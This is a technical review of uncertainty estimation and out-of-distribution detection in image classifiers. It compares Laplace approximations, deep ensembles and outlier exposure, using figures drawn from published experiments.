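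Tuning this one number can widen or narrow the Gaussian, but its shape comes from the Hessian. In *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) add hidden units to a trained network and set their outgoing weights to zero, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The units still change the curvature of the loss, and hence the variance, so their free weights can be trained to raise uncertainty on outliers. With more of this training, the resulting uncertainty depends more on the outliers and less on the training data.

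### The design study in *Laplace Redux*

By 2021 a user therefore had to choose which weights to treat as uncertain, how to approximate the curvature, how to set s², and how to turn the posterior into a prediction. Daxberger and colleagues compared most combinations of these choices on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, scoring them on in-distribution accuracy and OOD detection. For CIFAR-10, the OOD score is AUROC averaged over SVHN, CIFAR-100 and LSUN, a set of scene photographs.

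They recommend a last-layer approximation with Kronecker factors and the Gauss-Newton matrix, fitted after ordinary training (post hoc). The last layer beat the full set of weights in most post-hoc comparisons, which they attribute to less underfitting, and it needs much less computation. It also works with any architecture that ends in a fully connected layer. When a problem has no good pre-trained network and no known hyperparameters, they instead suggest treating all the weights as uncertain and tuning s² by marginal likelihood during training, which in their experience works reliably only with all the weights. On CIFAR-10, tuning during training only matched the post-hoc methods when they used data augmentation (random crops and similar changes to the training images), for which good settings are well known. Without augmentation, it could do better.

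The choice of curvature is less clear-cut than the recommendation suggests. Their text advises against the diagonal form, as significantly worse than KFAC, and presents KFAC as a good trade-off between quality and speed. A smaller experiment compares the forms directly. It uses a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST with s² tuned during training, and averages AUROC over MNIST, handwritten letters and Hiragana characters:

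| Form of the curvature | Accuracy | OOD AUROC | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 89.4% | 83.2% | 29.5 s |
| Kronecker | 89.9% | 83.6% | 30.6 s |
| Full | 89.8% | 87.6% | 62.8 s |

The Kronecker form loses no accuracy, but in OOD detection it barely differs from the diagonal and scores four points below the full matrix. These results come from one small network and three training runs, but they fit the fur-and-ears calculation, where correlations between weights matter most for images unlike the training set. Testing only on familiar images can therefore make those correlations look unimportant.

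The choice between the two Fisher matrices involves a similar trade-off. Whatever the form of the matrix, the empirical Fisher did better on OOD detection, and the Gauss-Newton matrix tended to do better on in-distribution scores. Daxberger and colleagues don't explain why. A plausible reason is that the empirical Fisher gives less weight to training images the network already fits well, which leaves more variance, although retuning s² should cancel part of that. The software uses the Gauss-Newton matrix by default, so users concerned mainly with OOD images may want to switch to the empirical Fisher.

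For this reason, the authors also carry a second variant through their later experiments, which uses the last layer, the full empirical Fisher and the probit formula. It gave much lower confidence on OOD images than the default, with almost the same AUROC. They chose it for its robustness in the design study, which used the same three CIFAR-10 OOD sets as the later comparison, so its scores there may make it look slightly better than it is.

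The probit formula was the best choice for last-layer predictions when computation was taken into account. Sampling was sometimes better for OOD detection, and the Laplace bridge was usually worse than probit while requiring the same amount of computation.

The accompanying software is a PyTorch library called *laplace*. In about ten lines of code, a user can load a trained network, choose a subset of weights and a form for the curvature, fit the approximation on the training set and tune s². By default, the library follows the recommendation above, using marginal likelihood to tune s² and the probit formula for classification. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* credits the library with setting off a flurry of research on Laplace approximations.

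### What it costs

In the 2020 paper, Kristiadi and colleagues timed several versions of the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. Fitting happens once, after training. Prediction times are for the whole test set.

| Method | Fitting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MAP network | none | 1.2 s |
| Last-layer Laplace | 23.0 s | 1.7 s |
| All-layer Laplace, diagonal | 22.9 s | 100.0 s |
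| All-layer Laplace, Kronecker | 78.1 s | 151.0 s |

Fitting takes little more than a minute for even the slowest version. The versions differ in prediction time. The all-layer versions predict by drawing 20 complete sets of weights. Running the plain network 20 times would take about 24 seconds, so most of the 151 seconds is presumably spent drawing the weights. Linearising avoids the draws but needs the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight for each test image, which also takes a lot of computation. The last-layer version needs one run of the network and a little matrix arithmetic.

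The pattern is the same for memory. For the CIFAR-10 network in *Laplace Redux*, the MAP network takes 11 MB, the default last-layer Laplace version takes 12 MB, and a deep ensemble of five MAP networks takes 55 MB.

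## Deep ensembles: training several networks and averaging them

A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several copies of the same network, each trained from a different random start. The different starts are meant to lead to different solutions, whereas a Laplace approximation stays close to one trained solution.

Training pushes every member towards the same labels on the training images, so the members also tend to agree on new images of the same kind. Training doesn't push them to agree on a different kind of image, such as a photograph of a mountain. Suppose three of five members classify that photograph as "ship", with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 85%. The other two pick "deer", with 90% and 80%, and give "ship" 5% and 10%. The members' own confidences average 88%, but the ensemble's confidence is the average probability of "ship", which is only 57%.

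This works in one direction only. For M members, where p_mk is the probability that member m gives to class k,

max_k (1/M) Σ_m p_mk ≤ (1/M) Σ_m max_k p_mk

The ensemble's confidence is therefore never higher than the average confidence of its members, and the two are equal only when the same class has the highest probability for every member. If all five had picked "ship", the ensemble's confidence would have equaled their average.

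### The procedure

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this as a way of getting uncertainty estimates. Their recipe for classification is short:

1. Choose the number of members M. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each network its own random initial weights.
3. Train each one separately on the whole training set, shuffling the images differently each time. The usual cross-entropy loss will do.
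4. For a test image, run all M networks and average their class probabilities with equal weights.

Older ensemble methods, such as those built from decision trees, often train each member on a random resample of the data to make the members differ. A typical resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training images, and neural networks do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse, and that random initial weights and shuffling the data supplied enough variety. Their method also includes optional adversarial training, which adds copies of the training images altered slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. This helped on MNIST, but on SVHN its small benefit faded as the ensemble grew, and most later work leaves it out.

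For unfamiliar classes, the ensembles were trained on MNIST and tested on letters, trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, and trained on the dogs in ImageNet and tested on its other classes. Adding members raised the entropy of the averaged prediction on the unseen classes. On the letters, it rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units of a single network at test time and averages several runs. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

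These results are mostly histograms of entropy. They show that uncertainty rises on unseen classes, which is weaker than showing that the images are ranked correctly. A further test, which comes closer to testing ranking, measured accuracy on a mixture of digits and letters, counting only predictions above a confidence threshold. Dropout still gave many confident answers on letters, while the ensemble gave far fewer.

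### Several peaks of the posterior

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is true and spreads probability over several settings only until the data identify the true one. An ensemble instead combines models to make a stronger one, which can help even if no single setting is right.

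Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reject this contrast. Ordinary training, they point out, is already a crude Bayesian approximation that puts the whole posterior on a single point. An ensemble puts it on M points:

p(θ | data) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m δ(θ − θ_m)

Here θ_m is the set of weights from run m, and δ is a spike with all its probability at zero. Substituting this expression into the integral over the weights gives exactly the ensemble's average. Each θ_m is at or near a peak of the posterior, so the ensemble covers several peaks but leaves out the spread around each one. A Laplace approximation includes that spread, but only for a single peak.

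The procedure doesn't make the runs land on peaks in proportion to their posterior probability, so the members are not proper samples from the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov reply that an average can be accurate without proper samples, as long as its settings fit the data well and make different predictions. The predictions must differ because a second setting that computes nearly the same function as the first adds almost nothing. Wilson and Izmailov therefore argue that five separate runs can approximate the integral better than many draws from around one peak, and they report experiments in which ensembles did so.

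### Average entropy and disagreement

Averaging the probabilities hides why the ensemble is uncertain. For example, with two classes, two members might predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for one image and both predict (0.5, 0.5) for another. The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both images, so the ensemble's confidence is 50% on each. But the uncertainty comes from disagreement between fairly confident members on the first image, and from each member's own uncertainty on the second.

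Entropy separates the two cases. The entropy of a prediction is H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Writing p̄ for the averaged prediction,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members. What remains is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the members' predictions to the ensemble's. It is zero when all members predict the same thing. For the two images:

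| Members' predictions | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

A blurred photograph that could be a car or a truck should give results like the second row, and a photograph of something outside the training classes should give results like the first. Disagreement should therefore be the better way to detect OOD images, because it leaves out ordinary ambiguity.

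On large images it turned out to be the worst of the scores. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and tested them on nine OOD sets, ranging from closely related ImageNet classes to medical images and noise. The first two columns below are averages over the nine sets:

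| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR95 on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, confidence | 84.5% | 66.6% | 60.8% |
| One network, entropy | 86.0% | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| One network, energy | 88.6% | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Ensemble, confidence | 86.7% | 63.5% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 88.2% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Ensemble, average member entropy | 88.1% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 83.5% | 78.8% | 90.1% |
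| Ensemble, average energy | 90.2% | 43.4% | 40.1% |

On the photographs of plants, disagreement accepts nine OOD images in ten, against about six in ten for the entropy of a single network.

Part of the explanation is that disagreement has an upper limit. With c classes, total entropy cannot exceed log c, so disagreement cannot exceed log c minus the average member entropy. If two-class members have an average entropy of 0.65 nats, disagreement can be at most about 0.04 nats. Members can therefore disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. In these experiments the members were often unsure about OOD images, as they should be, which left little room for disagreement. The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best score. This fits the explanation, because the images in ImageNet-O were chosen because a trained network was confident about them.

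The table also fits poorly with the argument that opened this section, because average member entropy doesn't measure whether the members agree, yet it captures the whole gain over a single network's entropy. Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler explanation. Each member is an imperfect OOD detector, different members make mistakes on different images, and averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. If so, averaging should help with any reasonable score, and it does help with energy. The energy score is −log Σ_k exp(z_k), which is low when the logits are large, so it keeps information about their overall size that softmax discards. Switching one network from entropy to energy lowers FPR95 by 14 points, while adding four more networks and keeping entropy lowers it by four, so it is probably worth trying a different score before training an ensemble.

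This result comes from one architecture on one training set, but an earlier paper reached a similar conclusion about disagreement. According to *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020), the members of an ordinary ensemble are not diverse enough, so a score based on pairwise disagreement can detect novel images less well than the entropy of the averaged prediction. The disagreement score does improve detection when the members are trained to disagree on OOD data, as the paper proposes. For an ordinary ensemble, total entropy or average member entropy is the safer choice.

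### What an ensemble costs

Computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of members, because each member needs its own training run, copy of the weights and forward pass for every test image (*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, 2024). The usual ensemble of five therefore requires five training runs and five forward passes per image.

Training takes the largest share of a deep ensemble's computing time. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) estimates that its networks took about three hours each to train on CIFAR-10 and 48 hours each on ImageNet. At that rate, an ensemble of five ImageNet networks takes 240 hours of computing, though with enough hardware the networks can all train in parallel.

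In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) found that a five-member ensemble took only about three times as long as one network to make predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set (3.8 seconds against 1.2). The ensemble needs five times as much memory, however. When memory is limited, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble, which means training one small network to imitate its averaged predictions.

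The returns diminish quickly. In their ImageNet experiment, the classification error fell like this:

| Members | Error | Average −log probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

The first four extra networks reduce the error by three points, and the next five reduce it by less than half a point. Ensembles improve accuracy as well as uncertainty estimates, whereas a Laplace approximation generally improves only the uncertainty estimates. However, a user who has downloaded a single network would have to train more networks to make an ensemble, while a Laplace approximation needs only the one they have.

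### Would one larger network do as well?

Ensembles may owe their better uncertainty estimates simply to their higher accuracy, since more accurate networks tend to estimate uncertainty better too. If so, someone with enough computing power to train five networks could train one larger network instead. Abe and colleagues argue that this is largely true, and that the members' disagreement provides no benefit that a single network could not.

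They begin with another split of uncertainty, defining the uncertainty of a prediction p as U(p) = 1 − Σ_k p_k², where p_k is the probability assigned to class k. The ensemble's uncertainty is then the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their predictions, summed over the classes. For example, if two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average uncertainty is 0.18 and the summed variance is 0.32, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.50.

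Variance and member uncertainty are both usually higher on unfamiliar images, and variance tends to rise with member uncertainty. The higher variance is therefore weaker evidence that disagreement reveals unfamiliarity than earlier papers took it to be. Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average member uncertainty. If disagreement carried information of its own, the unfamiliar images should show more of it. They tested ten five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. In every case the difference in expected variance was either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. With a Gaussian process, a model for which the Bayesian calculation can be done exactly, variance stayed much higher on unfamiliar inputs after the same adjustment, so the test can detect a difference.

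The variance, or disagreement, between members measures how much averaging their predictions improves on their average Brier score for an image. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. If the first class is correct, the two members score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82, while their averaged prediction scores 0.50. The improvement is 0.32, which is exactly the variance, and the two are equal for any image and any label.

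A single larger network improves predictions on much the same images as an ensemble does. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as the correlation between the improvements from two ensembles of equal performance.

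The last and broadest experiment used 137 existing networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, together with four-member ensembles. Among single networks, error on a shifted test set was nearly a linear function of error on the original one. The ensembles fell on the same line, with fitted coefficients that differed by at most 1%. The results were similar for Brier score, log-probability and a squared version of calibration error. On each measure, an ensemble did about as well on shifted images as a single network that performed equally well on the original test set. This was also true of ensembles that mixed different architectures.

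#### How far the objection reaches

All of these tests use images of classes the networks were trained on. CIFAR-10.1, the corrupted images and the rest are OOD only in style or source, like the dog in fog. The experiments therefore measure accuracy and calibration under a shift, not how well a larger network flags a new class.

Xia and Bouganis did use new classes, and their results support half of the objection. They too found that, for a given average member entropy, members disagreed about as much on familiar images as on OOD images, though slightly more on Textures. But they compared their ensemble only with its own members, which had an average error of 19.0% against the ensemble's 16.3%. Neither study shows whether one network with an error of 16.3% would have detected OOD images as well as the ensemble.

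The meaning of "equally good" also matters. Abe and colleagues matched networks on Brier score, which rewards good probabilities as well as correct labels. Equal accuracy is a looser match. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), a pair of smaller networks and one deeper, wider network both reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the pair had a calibration error of 1.4% and the single network had 3.3%. The pair also gave the correct labels a higher average log-probability (−0.175 against −0.215). So the claim that a larger network of equal accuracy is just as good is too strong, but this comparison doesn't contradict the claim that a larger network with equally good probabilities is just as good.

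Abe and colleagues also offer a practical defence of ensembles. Training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, whereas training the same network four more times and averaging all five reliably improves on the first. They still regard ensembles as a dependable way to improve a model, but they warn against treating the disagreement between members as a trustworthy measure of uncertainty in its own right.

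### A Laplace approximation for every member

Ensembles cover several peaks with no width and a Laplace approximation gives width to one peak, so combining the two is a natural idea. Eschenhagen and colleagues fit a last-layer Laplace approximation to each member of a trained ensemble. The posterior becomes a mixture of M Gaussians:

p(θ | data) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m N(θ_m, Σ_m)

To predict, each member shrinks its logits with the probit formula and applies softmax, and the ensemble averages the resulting probabilities. In principle, members with a higher marginal likelihood should get more weight, but Eschenhagen and colleagues kept the weights equal because the marginal likelihoods barely differed between members.

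They tested five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, repeating each experiment five times:

| Method | Confidence on CIFAR-10 | Confidence on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, LSUN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 97.2% | 79.2% | 91.7% | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.1% | 64.8% | 93.6% | 95.4% | 90.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1% | 70.7% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 91.3% |
| Ensemble with Laplace | 93.8% | 61.2% | 96.2% | 96.9% | 92.0% |

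The Laplace approximation lowers confidence on CIFAR-100 more than the ensemble does, but the ensemble ranks the images better on all three OOD sets. Combining them raises the ensemble's AUROC by 0.7 to 0.9 points, several times the standard error. This takes little extra time or memory. Fitting took 156 seconds, prediction time rose from 3.8 to 4.0 seconds, and memory went from 55 MB to 58 MB.

They tuned the prior variance by choosing the largest value that kept average confidence above 94% on 2,000 test images. Because these images came from the test set, confidence on familiar images looks somewhat better controlled than it would be on fresh data. This should affect AUROC less, because the tuning used no OOD images and set only one number. The single networks were right 94.8% of the time, so an average confidence of 93.8% is already slightly low. The same problem seems to appear in their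 ImageNet experiments with corrupted images, where the combination was better calibrated than the plain ensemble under heavy corruption but worse calibrated under light corruption, which they attribute to underconfidence.

#### What changes with 10 or 20 members

Jordahn and colleagues looked into this systematically. They trained each network 30 times and built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members, with and without a Gaussian around each member. Besides last-layer Laplace, they tried a more flexible version of it and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through during extra training. They tuned the prior variance separately for each member, by validation likelihood. On CIFAR-100, the results on familiar images were:

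| Members | Log-probability, plain | Log-probability, with Laplace | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −0.997 | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| 2 | −0.885 | −0.884 | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | −0.799 | −0.813 | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 10 | −0.770 | −0.792 | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| 20 | −0.755 | −0.779 | 4.9% | 8.2% |

Laplace helps a single network, barely changes the log-probability of a two-network ensemble, and hurts ensembles of five or more. On CIFAR-10, the effect also reverses between two and five members. Accuracy is practically identical with and without Laplace, so the larger ensembles get worse only in their predicted probabilities.

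The inequality from the start of this section explains much of it. If every member were perfectly calibrated, with average confidence equal to its accuracy of 73.5%, the ensemble's average confidence could be at most 73.5%. But 20 members together are right 79.2% of the time, so the ensemble would be underconfident by at least 5.7 points. Plain members are overconfident, which offsets part of this effect. Laplace removes that overconfidence, so averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident. Consistent with this, Jordahn and colleagues found that shrinking all the Gaussians by a common factor improved the log-probability of every Laplace ensemble they tried it on.

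For OOD detection, by contrast, the ensembles with Gaussians had a higher AUROC than plain ensembles at every ensemble size, with SVHN and the other CIFAR set as OOD images. With 10 or 20 members, however, the margin was very small and came with worse probabilities on familiar images. The best kind of Gaussian also varied with the network and the training set.

Their advice depends on the memory budget. With room for only one or two networks, a last-layer Laplace approximation improves results with little overhead. With room for more, adding members improves predictions on familiar images more than adding Laplace approximations does. On CIFAR-10, five plain members reach a log-probability of −0.151, while two members with Laplace reach −0.171. Jordahn and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict at larger ensemble sizes may be partly due to tuning each member separately. Eschenhagen and colleagues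 chose one prior variance for the whole ensemble, which can account for the confidence that averaging has already removed.

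## Outlier exposure: training on images from outside the task

Deep ensembles and Laplace approximations don't need images from outside the task. But when a network is trained only on images of ships and deer, for example, the cross-entropy loss depends only on its outputs for those images and does not specify what it should output for a mountain. Hendrycks and colleagues address this with outlier exposure, which adds outside images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images.

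Outlier exposure assumes that a network trained to separate the task's images from a large and varied collection of others will learn cues that also work on kinds of image it wasn't trained on, so the collection doesn't need to cover every kind. To test this assumption fairly, Hendrycks and colleagues keep the outliers used in training separate from the OOD images used in testing.

### The loss

For a network with c classes, the training loss is

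average of −log p_y over the task images + λ × average of −(1/c) Σ_k log p_k over the auxiliary outliers

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, and it reaches its minimum, log c, when the model assigns all classes equal probability.

Suppose there are ten classes and the network gives an outlier 91% for "ship" and 1% for each of the other nine. The penalty is

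−(log 0.91 + 9 log 0.01) / 10 = 4.15

against a minimum of log 10 = 2.30. Its derivative with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus 0.1, which is 0.81 for "ship" and −0.09 for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore lowers the "ship" logit and raises the other nine until all ten are equal. In effect, the outlier is an ordinary training example whose label is 10% of everything.

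Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images, a value at which classification accuracy barely changes. To choose it without using the test sets, they made validation outliers from noise and from damaged task images, such as images cut into 16 patches and shuffled.

### The original experiments

The 2018 experiments cover five training sets. In most cases, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network normally and then fine-tuned a copy with outliers for ten epochs (passes through the task's training set). For SVHN and the two CIFAR sets, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures from the web. For the larger images, they came from the about 22,000 classes of ImageNet-22K, excluding the standard 1,000. The results below are averages over eight or nine OOD test sets. For FPR95, OOD images are the positives here.

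| Trained on | FPR95, plain | FPR95, with outliers | AUROC, plain | AUROC, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Outlier exposure sometimes generalises well to images unlike the training outliers. The SVHN classifier was trained with only natural photographs as outliers, yet its FPR95 on emojis and other icons fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. But on some OOD sets it barely helped or didn't help, which the averages don't show. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the CIFAR-100 classifier's FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. The Places365 classifier did not improve on photographs from 69 other scene categories (87.3% before, 87.5% after), so the cues that separate scenes from ImageNet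 images evidently don't separate one kind of scene from another.

Fine-tuning a network with outliers takes less compute than training it with them from the start. On CIFAR-10, training with outliers from the start gave an FPR95 of 6.2%, compared with 9.5% for fine-tuning, and also cut the classification error from 5.2% to 4.3%.

A score that uses all the class probabilities should also work better for such a network than confidence, because training acts on all of them. If an outlier gets 46% for "ship", 46% for "deer" and 1% for each other class, its confidence is half what it was in the example above, but the penalty only falls from 4.15 to 3.84. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the penalty as the score, with low values marking outliers, FPR95 fell from 38.5% to 33.3% for CIFAR-100 and from 14.0% to 7.5% for Tiny ImageNet.

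### What such a network estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what prediction this loss would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Take one image x, which might turn up among the task images or among the outliers, and let

q = p(x | task) / (p(x | task) + λ p(x | outliers))

This is the probability that x is a task image if outliers turn up λ times as often as task images. The task term of the loss pulls the prediction towards the true class probabilities with weight q, and the outlier term pulls it towards the uniform distribution with weight 1 − q. Cross-entropy against two targets is lowest at their weighted average, so the ideal prediction for class k is

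p_k = q × p(k | x, task) + (1 − q) / c

Confidence therefore depends on both how much the image looks like the task's images and how clear its class is. With ten classes, an unmistakable ship with q = 0.5 gets a confidence of 55%. An image that certainly belongs to the task, but could equally be a cat or a dog, gets 50%, so the detector ranks it as more likely to be OOD than the ship. If the OOD test images came from the same source as the auxiliary outliers, ranking by q alone would be optimal.

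They usually don't, and then the class information helps. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a network with an extra output that estimates q directly. This discriminator shares every layer but the last with the classifier. They used outliers from OpenImages, a large general photo collection, and measured FPR95 with in-distribution images as the positives. For CIFAR-10:

| OOD images | Plain network | Outlier exposure | Discriminator alone | Discriminator × class probability |
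|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 47.9% | 9.6% | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| Faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 53.9% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 77.5% | 58.8% |
| OpenImages, new images | 63.7% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The discriminator beats outlier exposure on house numbers, but on CIFAR-100 it does much worse than a plain network trained without outliers. This is because it has learned to distinguish CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, and CIFAR-100 looks like CIFAR-10. Multiplying the discriminator's score by the classifier's largest class probability removes most of this deficit. Outlier exposure already combines these two signals, which may be much of the reason it still performs well on datasets similar to CIFAR-10.

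Over five combinations of task and outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 19.5% for outlier exposure, 19.3% for a classifier with an extra "background" class and 18.4% for the combined score in the last column, compared with 60.8% for the plain network. The exact form of the loss makes little difference here. Performance depends much more on the choice of outliers, as the bottom row shows. The network accepts 3.5% of new images from the collection that supplied its outliers, but 42% of Tiny Images and 54% of CIFAR-100. The formula for p_k covers only images that one of the two training sources could produce, so how the network treats other images has to be tested.

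### Choosing the outliers

The variety of the outlier images matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from some of the CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. It was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes made almost no difference. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million Tiny Images reduced performance negligibly. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest OOD images but slightly worsened detection of noise, so a collection containing only outliers that resemble the task's images isn't ideal either.

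The collection behind the original CIFAR results is no longer officially available. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts how Prabhu and Birhane found that 80 Million Tiny Images used racist and misogynistic slurs as category names. Its creators withdrew it instead of cleaning it, on the grounds that it was too large to check and its images too small for people to recognise reliably. Researchers have since gone in different directions:

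- Kristiadi and colleagues use ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.
- Bitterwolf and colleagues use OpenImages for their main results.
- *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses 300,000 images that Hendrycks and colleagues had cleaned and kept from the old collection.
- Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation*, still list 80 Million Tiny Images itself.

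Results for "outlier exposure on CIFAR" from different papers may therefore come from quite different training data.

#### Overlap with the task and with the test

Both CIFAR data sets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their outliers. Other images of the same classes, such as cats, remained. A few of these do little harm, but a large share can make the detector flag the task's own classes. Suppose a tenth of the task images and 1% of the outliers show cats, and the cats look alike in both. With λ = 0.5, the formula above gives q = 0.10 / 0.105 for a clear cat, and the ideal confidence is 96%. If a tenth of the outliers were cats, the ideal confidence would fall to 70%, and the detector would start flagging cats.

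Outlier exposure looks better than it is when the training outliers resemble the test images. For CIFAR, OpenOOD takes its training outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that appear neither in CIFAR nor in the test sets. But Tiny ImageNet, one of its two near sets, also comes from ImageNet. Under this protocol, *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that outlier exposure lowers a CIFAR-100 classifier's FPR95 from 54.8% to 30.7% on the near sets but only from 58.7% to 54.8% on the far sets. The other near set is CIFAR-10, on which the CIFAR-100 classifiers of both Hendrycks and colleagues and Bitterwolf and colleagues gained little or nothing. Most of the near-set gain therefore probably comes from Tiny ImageNet, whose images share their source and style with the training outliers.

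*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that outliers from another data set teach the detector to distinguish data sets, when it should learn to distinguish known from unknown classes. Two findings in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fit this. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the same 597 classes as outliers got better at detecting most sets of new classes but not MNIST, whose digits look nothing like photographs. Its accuracy also fell by more than 10% on images of the known classes that had changed in style or quality, a drop that accuracy on the ordinary test set would not reveal.

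#### Fields without an obvious collection

Outliers for everyday photographs can come from the web, but Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where they would come from in specialised fields such as medical analysis. If a network that reads chest X-rays were trained with holiday pictures as outliers, it would probably learn to tell X-rays from other images, which would not help it detect an unknown disease. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of faults in industrial machines, where recordings of healthy machines are plentiful but defects are too rare to provide a varied set of outliers.

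Some fields build their own outlier sets. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies outlier exposure to photographs of plant diseases, using a purpose-made outlier set. Driving researchers paste foreign objects into road scenes, according to *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), but the objects vary between methods, and little research examines how the choice of objects affects detection.

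### Generated outliers

If no suitable collection exists, one can try to generate outliers, but early attempts worked poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy images memorised the noise and failed to detect new outliers. They also tried a generator that produces images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained this way had an FPR95 of 37.3%, worse than the 32.3% of a plain network. Fine-tuning that classifier with real outliers lowered its FPR95 to 11.8%.

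Diffusion models, which turn noise into realistic pictures step by step, have revived the idea of generating outlier images. Dream-OOD, described in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), uses only the task's images and class names. It learns where each class lies in the diffusion model's text-prompt space, picks points at the unlikely edges and turns them into pictures. *BOOD* (2025) picks points near the boundaries between classes and uses them in place of the class name in the prompt. *GOOD* (2025) trains no new generator. At each diffusion step, it adjusts the picture slightly so that an existing classifier scores it as more unfamiliar.

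These methods depend on a diffusion model that can generate images from the task's domain. *RODEO* (2025) reports that images from two popular text-to-image systems were too far from the task's images to serve as near outliers, possibly because the systems were trained mostly on natural images and portraits. This is a problem for the fields that most need generated outliers. Generating varied outliers is also difficult, and *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it a key challenge.

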